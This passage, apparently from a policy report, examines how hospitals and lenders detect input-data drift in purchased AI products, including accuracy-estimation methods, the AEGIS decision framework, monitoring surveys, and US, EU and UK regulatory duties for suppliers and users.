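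### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Since outcomes arrive late, several methods estimate accuracy from the inputs and scores alone. The simplest assumes that the product's probabilities are correct. Suppose the product gives 100 patients a risk of 60% each and 900 patients a risk of 5% each, and flags the first group. The expected number of true cases is then 60 among the flagged patients and 45 among the rest. The estimated positive predictive value is 60%, and the estimated sensitivity is 60 out of 105, or 57%.

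This method works only if the product is well calibrated on the new data, which is uncertain after an input shift. In the hospital that changed its glucose units, the product predicted a risk below 0.5% for every patient and flagged nobody. From those predictions, the method would estimate fewer than five cases per 1,000 patients and an accuracy above 99%.

The ovarian tumour model ADNEX shows the size of the error in a milder, real case. Its probabilities added up to about 353 malignant tumours, but there were 434. It flagged 578 women, so the positive predictive value estimated from those probabilities could have been at most about 61% (353/578). The actual value was 72%.

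Another method reweights old records with known outcomes so that they resemble the new ones. For example, a product might catch 90% of cases in people under 70 and 70% in older people. If older people's share of cases rises from 20% to 50%, the product's estimated sensitivity falls from 86% to 80%. The method assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of features may change but the risk for any given set of features stays the same. It also needs old records similar to the new ones. A new scanner or a change of units breaks the covariate shift assumption and often leaves no old records that are similar enough.

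The third approach compares several models trained for the same task. When they disagree more than they used to, some of them must be making more mistakes. Afdideh and colleagues suggest this as an addition to AEGIS. The approach assumes that the models don't all make the same mistake, but models that share a faulty input may well agree on the wrong answer.

In recent tests on medical images, the confidence of Soliman's lung-nodule detector barely changed when a different reconstruction filter altered its measurements, so an estimate based on that confidence would have missed the problem. Stammel and colleagues had more success using redrawn X-rays, but only in predicting whether accuracy would rise or fall.

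No calculation can avoid these assumptions, because two sites can send identical inputs and still have different outcomes. The only direct check is to look at a small sample of real outcomes. A doctor could review some unflagged cases each month, though most would reveal little. At Michigan, version 2 of the sepsis model caught 60% of the cases it could score, and only about 2% of unflagged encounters involved sepsis, so a random review of 100 unflagged encounters would find about two misses. Drawing more of the sample from cases just below the threshold would probably find more misses, if the product still ranks patients reasonably well.

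### From a drift score to a decision: AEGIS

Afdideh and colleagues designed AEGIS for products whose suppliers retrain them regularly. In each round, the system tests the retrained model on a fixed reference set and uses drift scores and accuracy to choose one of four predefined decisions. It also has a separate alarm for the model already in use.

In a March preprint, Afdideh and colleagues set out checks that run in order of seriousness. In the sepsis demonstration, the system rejects a new model if its sensitivity is below 0.65. It sends the model to clinical review if sensitivity is only just above that threshold, or is more than 0.015 below the first model's 0.723. Minor drift leads to conditional approval, which means closer monitoring, and a model that passes every check gets full approval. The alarm goes off if the current model performs badly on new cases or drift is major.

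The first six rounds used data from one hospital and led to approval each time. The researchers then created problems on purpose:

| Round | Problem | Sensitivity on the reference set | Drift score | Decision on the new model | Alarm on the current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | New data come from the second hospital | 0.809 | 0.412 | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Second hospital's data are in the training set | 0.702 | 0.000 | Clinical review | No |
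| 8 | 100 patients with extremely distorted values | 0.697 | 1.000 | Approval | Yes |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted features and outcomes | 0.428 | 1.000 | Rejection | Yes |

A simpler system with only the sensitivity floor would have reacted to round 10 and missed the other three. Keeping the alarm separate is sensible because the hospital has two decisions to make. After round 10, its current model was performing poorly and it had no replacement.

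Round 8 is less reassuring, because the new model received full approval despite having a lower sensitivity than the one sent to clinical review in round 7. Afdideh and colleagues explain that the full system defers the comparison with the first model in this situation, and that a version without this rule would have chosen clinical review. A hospital might well prefer clinical review, since badly distorted incoming data are a reason to examine any new model more closely.

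A second demonstration used a model that outlines brain tumours on scans. The alarm went off whenever the model scored lower on the latest batch than on the previous one. In round 3, its average overlap with the experts' outlines fell from 0.748 to 0.745, where 1 is perfect, and this set off the alarm. Afdideh and colleagues consider the alarm correct. But scores varied so much between patients, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, that a drop of 0.003 could easily be chance. Because the rule has no margin, it would go off about half the time even if nothing had changed.

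The team acknowledges that these are tests of the decision rules on stored data. The sepsis model would not work at the bedside in its present form because it uses measurements from the patient's whole stay in intensive care. One of its most influential features is the length of that stay, which nobody knows until it ends. The researchers also call their thresholds illustrative, so a hospital would have to set its own.

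### How many hospitals monitor

Few studies follow products in daily use. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 and found 18 studies of clinical AI after development. Only some of those monitored a live product, and radiology was over-represented. The review also found that hospitals could act on monitoring more easily when they had already decided who would respond and how.

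Surveys suggest that many US hospitals do monitor. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report the answers of hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024:

| Evaluation or monitoring after the product went live | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| For all or most models | 58% |
| For some or few models | 20% |
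| Don't know | 18% |

The answers came from the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer, so "don't know" is a worrying reply. The other figures may be too high, because hospitals reported on themselves and the survey counts any evaluation after release, even a single check in the first month. Only 51% of hospitals responded, though the researchers weighted the answers to allow for this. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also gives 58%, but it uses the same survey, so it is not independent confirmation.

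The work is growing quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that hospitals with any AI had an average of nine uses for it in 2025, out of 16 listed in the survey. Each use may need its own reference data, thresholds and person to answer alarms. In a survey of 25 health system executives, described in Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, 92% said they evaluated outside suppliers' AI before using it, but only 11 had a data platform or other environment for testing it. Some found validation difficult when the AI was built into a supplier's larger system, as Epic's sepsis model is.

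Hospitals that don't monitor for drift can't rely on incident reports to reveal it. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) assessed the FDA's database of adverse events for about 950 AI devices. Afdideh and colleagues, citing that work, note that the database has no way to record drift, because a gradual loss of accuracy is not an adverse event. A missed cancer might be reported as one, but a single report can't show that the product used to catch nine in ten cancers and now catches eight in ten.

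## What regulators require of suppliers and users

Few laws require a hospital or a lender to run the tests that would reveal a change in input data. Regulators mostly address the supplier, and mostly before the product goes on sale, but the inputs come from the user or from a third company whose machine or software produces them. In 2026 US regulators withdrew one rule that helped users judge whether a product suited their data, and they softened another, while the EU postponed its own.

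### US medical devices: clearance and planned changes

The FDA regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. This includes products that read mammograms or eye photographs. Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the supplier shows that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device go through the De Novo process, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval.

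The required tests depend on the type of device. For software that diagnoses retinal disease, federal rules require the supplier to provide clinical accuracy figures, explain how the camera affects performance, and offer a programme that teaches staff to take good photographs. The hospital does not have to repeat any test on its own patients.

Clearance is also weak evidence of results in daily use. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. A product can be accurate without such a trial, but tests on stored cases would not have revealed the file-format fault in Toronto.

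A supplier that changes a cleared product in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes the FDA has approved in advance. The plan describes each intended change, how it will be developed and tested, and its risks. The FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that it covers all three routes to market and explains when a change still needs a new submission.

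For example, a mammography supplier could plan to set a separate threshold for each new model of machine. The plan might require 5,000 local images and a minimum sensitivity before any new threshold is used. This would make recalibration much faster. However, the plan covers only changes that the supplier makes to its own product, so it would not take effect if a hospital upgraded its machine and nobody told the supplier.

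### The FDA's unfinished guidance on monitoring

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that suppliers describe their product's inputs, test it on data from several sites and explain how they will watch for changes in performance after release. It also includes an example of a model card, a short summary of how a model works and how well it performed in tests.

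The FDA has not finalized the draft, which is marked on its cover as not for implementation. The agency put it on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026, then moved it to the top list for fiscal 2027, which began in October, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Even a final version would be guidance rather than binding law.

Suppliers want the draft changed first. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, the two main US device industry groups object that it was written with complex AI in mind and would apply the same approach to simple systems. They have a point about cost, since a product with three inputs needs less monitoring than one with 66. But the invented glucose model in the first section had only one input, and a change of units disabled it, so the number of inputs is a poor guide to how much testing each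 input needs.

Suppliers and hospitals already have some binding duties after release. Suppliers must investigate complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. A gradual loss of accuracy may never lead to such a report.

### What ECRI will measure, and when

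On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a US nonprofit that tests medical devices, announced an FDA contract to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 such devices. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from devices in use at a group of US hospitals, publish the results on a website with performance dashboards, and test selected devices in its own laboratory.

ECRI has not yet named the devices or defined the performance measures. It will recruit hospitals until March 2027. If the 12 months of data collection begin after that, the full analysis cannot appear before spring 2028. ECRI could publish sooner if it uses data that hospitals already hold.

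Whether the project can detect input shifts will depend on what it measures. Monthly alert rates for each machine and software version, like those that revealed the jump in Aberdeen, would be more useful than a yearly accuracy figure for each product. Hospitals that volunteer may also have better data and more technical staff than others, so the dashboards could overstate typical performance.

ECRI also runs a voluntary channel for reporting problems, which it extended to AI in August. ECRI (2026) surveyed 124 people, mostly hospital safety and quality leaders. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% were unsure. Voluntary reports can't be used to calculate an error rate because so many of the people who would file them don't know whether they have seen an error.

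### Whether a sepsis alert is a device

US law excludes some software that supports doctors' decisions from the definition of a device. Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* sets out the legal tests, all of which the software must pass. In simplified form, it must:

- not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from monitoring equipment
- work with ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses and single test results
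- support a professional's decision rather than dictate it
- let the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently

Mammography and eye-screening products fail the first test. Sepsis alerts are harder to classify. The FDA has treated at least one, Prenosis' Sepsis ImmunoScore, as a device, and authorised it in April 2024. Other alerts are built into health record software, and the suppliers make the first judgement about whether these alerts need FDA review. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that developers can find this judgement difficult.

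The FDA revised its guidance on these tests on 6 January 2026. Under the previous version, a tool for urgent decisions generally counted as a device. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) explains that urgency is now one factor in the fourth test, and that it counts against a tool because a doctor with little time may accept a recommendation without checking it. An urgent sepsis alert can therefore still fall outside device regulation.

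Whether software counts as a device also depends on its inputs. Continuous or repeated measurements form a "pattern", according to Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, but vital signs taken at separate visits generally do not, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026). A hypothetical tool that calculates a risk once, at admission, from age, diagnoses and a single lactate result, and shows the doctor how much each contributed, is probably not a device. A tool that reads the heart rate from a monitor every minute and pages a nurse probably is one.

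The Epic sepsis model falls between the two. It uses ordinary chart entries, but it recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes as new vital signs arrive, and few nurses could check the reasoning of a model with 66 features. The last two facts suggest it is a device, but the guidance is not binding and a supplier could argue the opposite. The classification matters because a tool that is not a device needs no clearance, and its supplier does not have to report malfunctions to the FDA.

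### The disclosure rule for tools in health records

For predictive tools inside health records, a different rule has partly filled this gap. To take part in certain Medicare programmes, US hospitals need health record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists them, including the intended patients, the training data, known limits, test results, and plans for maintenance and monitoring. Suppliers also had to manage the tool's risks.

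The rule did not set a minimum accuracy or require a test at each hospital. But a buyer who knew where the training data came from could at least ask whether its own laboratory and patients were similar.

ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, repeals these requirements from 28 December 2026, so the disclosure duty has about three weeks left. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) says the aim is to reduce the burden on developers and encourage innovation. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers to check what obligations they still have under customer contracts, anti-discrimination laws and, where it applies, FDA regulation.

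ONC relied partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. When it first proposed the repeal, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The people who most need a model card are the committee that chooses the product and the analysts who connect it to the hospital's data, and they might consult it only a few times. Nurses may well rarely read the card during a shift, but low use by clinicians is weak evidence that it has no value to the committee and analysts. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements as they were.

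### The EU AI Act: broad duties, later dates

The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of product than the US rules and gives the user explicit duties. In the Act, the supplier is a "provider" and the user is a "deployer". Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness and many AI medical devices.

Before release, the provider must manage risks, use suitable training and test data, and complete a conformity assessment. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The provider must state the accuracy in the instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its operating environment. Running the system with missing features or changed units would be a natural way to test this resilience, but the article does not require such a test or set a pass mark.

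After release, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. To the extent that the deployer controls the input data, it must also ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty would probably apply to a hospital that switched its glucose results to another unit.

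None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July delayed them. Leaseurope (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) places credit assessment among the stand-alone systems, while AI in medical devices generally counts as built into a product. EU medical device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products in use, but it has no equivalent of the deployer's duty to look after input data.

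The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the start date, unless their design later changes significantly. A locked model sold in 2027 could therefore remain exempt from the new duties for years while its input data change. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

Users who try to fix an input shift themselves may take on the provider's duties, because a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes responsible for them. Choosing a threshold within the range that the supplier allows should be safe, but retraining the model on local records without the supplier's involvement could well count as a substantial modification. Hospitals should therefore settle who is responsible before they start tuning.

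### Monitoring rules in the UK

New rules on monitoring medical devices took effect in England, Wales and Scotland on 16 June 2025. Each manufacturer must have a plan for collecting data on its device's safety and performance throughout the device's life. It must report serious incidents within 15 days at most, half the previous limit, and must also report a significant rise in the number or severity of incidents. These trend reports are more useful than single incident reports for detecting gradual shifts, but someone has to recognise the incidents first.

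These duties belong to the manufacturer. NHS organisations have separate duties under DCB0160, a safety standard for health software. They must assess clinical risks before they deploy a product and when they modify it. The standard is not specific to AI and does not set a method for measuring a model's accuracy on local data.

Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all moved oversight of medical AI from approval towards real-world use in 2026. Harvey warns that patients will benefit only if somebody enforces and pays for the monitoring. In the US, the FDA's contract with ECRI fits Harvey's description of this shift much better than ONC's repeal does.

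### Credit models that banks buy

US bank supervisors put more of the work on the user. Their 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) asked banks to validate purchased models on much the same principles as models they had built themselves. Banks were supposed to obtain the supplier's test results, compare the model's predictions with outcomes among their own customers, and have a plan in case the supplier withdrew the model.

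The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. In its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve says it expects the new version to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models. The new guidance still covers ordinary scoring models, but Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* reports that it excludes generative AI and AI agents.

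The new guidance still covers third-party models, with an approach that Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* describes as more proportional and less prescriptive. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes a statement from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the agencies, that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors keep their general powers over unsafe banking, but a bank that skips local validation of a purchased score faces less regulatory risk than before.

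A bank that compared predictions with outcomes would not have caught the Equifax date error in time, because borrowers usually take months to fall behind on payments. It would have needed to monitor the incoming attributes. The CFPB's 2025 order to review major system changes applies only to Equifax.

### Who should pay for local testing

Suppliers argue that broad requirements take up time they could use to improve their products. They also usually lack the user's data, so they cannot do all of the testing even if the law requires it. Hospitals reply that cutting a supplier's duties does not remove the work. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that many commenters on the ONC rule made this argument. They expected that they would have to verify products themselves and feared that suppliers would sell back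 the lost functions as premium features.

ONC answered that customers probably already pay for these functions in the overall price, and that a separate charge would at least let them see the cost. But its economic analysis assumes that suppliers will invest their savings in innovation rather than cut prices. Hospitals that replace the lost information with their own tests can therefore expect to pay for those tests on top of what they pay now.

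Much of the disagreement comes from treating local testing as one job. Some of the work is the same everywhere, such as writing the input checks or finding out what happens when all the laboratory results disappear. The rest depends on the site. As an invented example, suppose a full test takes 300 hours, of which 200 are the same for every customer. The 95 organisations that use version 2 of Epic's sepsis model would spend 28,500 hours if each did everything itself, but the total would fall to 9,700 hours (200 + 95 × 100) if the supplier did the common part once and shared it. The saving grows with the number of customers, which is a good argument for making the supplier do the common part.

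Responsibility for local testing is harder to assign. The hospital has the data, but a small hospital pays nearly as much for testing as a large one and gets a much less precise result, because it has fewer true cases. Public money can help. The FDA is paying ECRI to pool results across hospitals, which could let a small hospital look up how a product performed on the same equipment elsewhere, though it would still have to check its own data feed.

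ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, wants suppliers to provide something like a nutrition label, so that buyers can see which evidence applies to their patients and where they need to evaluate the product locally. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to switch a product off. ONC is about to stop requiring such a label for tools in health records, so hospitals will have to ask for it in their contracts.

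### Changes that no rule clearly covers

The clearest gap in the rules concerns software updates by third parties. When a mammography machine's manufacturer changes its image processing, it has to make sure the machine remains safe and effective, but it does not have to test every AI product that reads the images. In the EU and the UK, the AI supplier has a general duty to monitor its product, but it may not know about the update. The hospital knows, or could find out, but may not realise that the update matters for the AI product.

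| Change | Who makes it | Who must check the effect on the AI product |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the AI model | AI supplier | The supplier, under device law |
| New image processing on a mammography machine | Machine manufacturer | Nobody has a clear duty at the time of the update |
| New unit or code for a blood test | Hospital or laboratory | No specific US duty; the deployer in the EU, from 2028 |
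| More antibiotic orders, or older patients | Nobody in particular | The supplier in the EU and UK, through general monitoring, if the tool is a device |
| New code for calculating credit attributes | Credit bureau | The bureau must keep its reports accurate; no binding rule makes a lender retest its own models |
| A law that changes what "current" means on a loan | Legislature | Nobody has a clear duty |

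Regulations cover population shifts and changes in medical practice nearly as poorly as they cover third-party updates. In the US, the supplier may have to monitor these changes if the FDA made this a condition of authorising the product, but no general rule requires a hospital to measure accuracy again when its patients change. If a sepsis alert does not count as a medical device, FDA rules do not require even the supplier to monitor them.

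The credit bureaus' duty of accuracy does not help when a law such as the CARES Act changes what "current" means, because the data are still legally accurate.

Contracts can close some of these gaps sooner than new laws. A hospital can ask the machine's manufacturer for 30 days' notice of any update that might alter the images, and for sample images made with the old and new software. It can ask the AI supplier to list the software versions it has tested and to recheck the threshold for each new version. Both requests are easiest to make before the hospital signs, and a large hospital group or a national screening service is more likely to get what it asks for than a single clinic.
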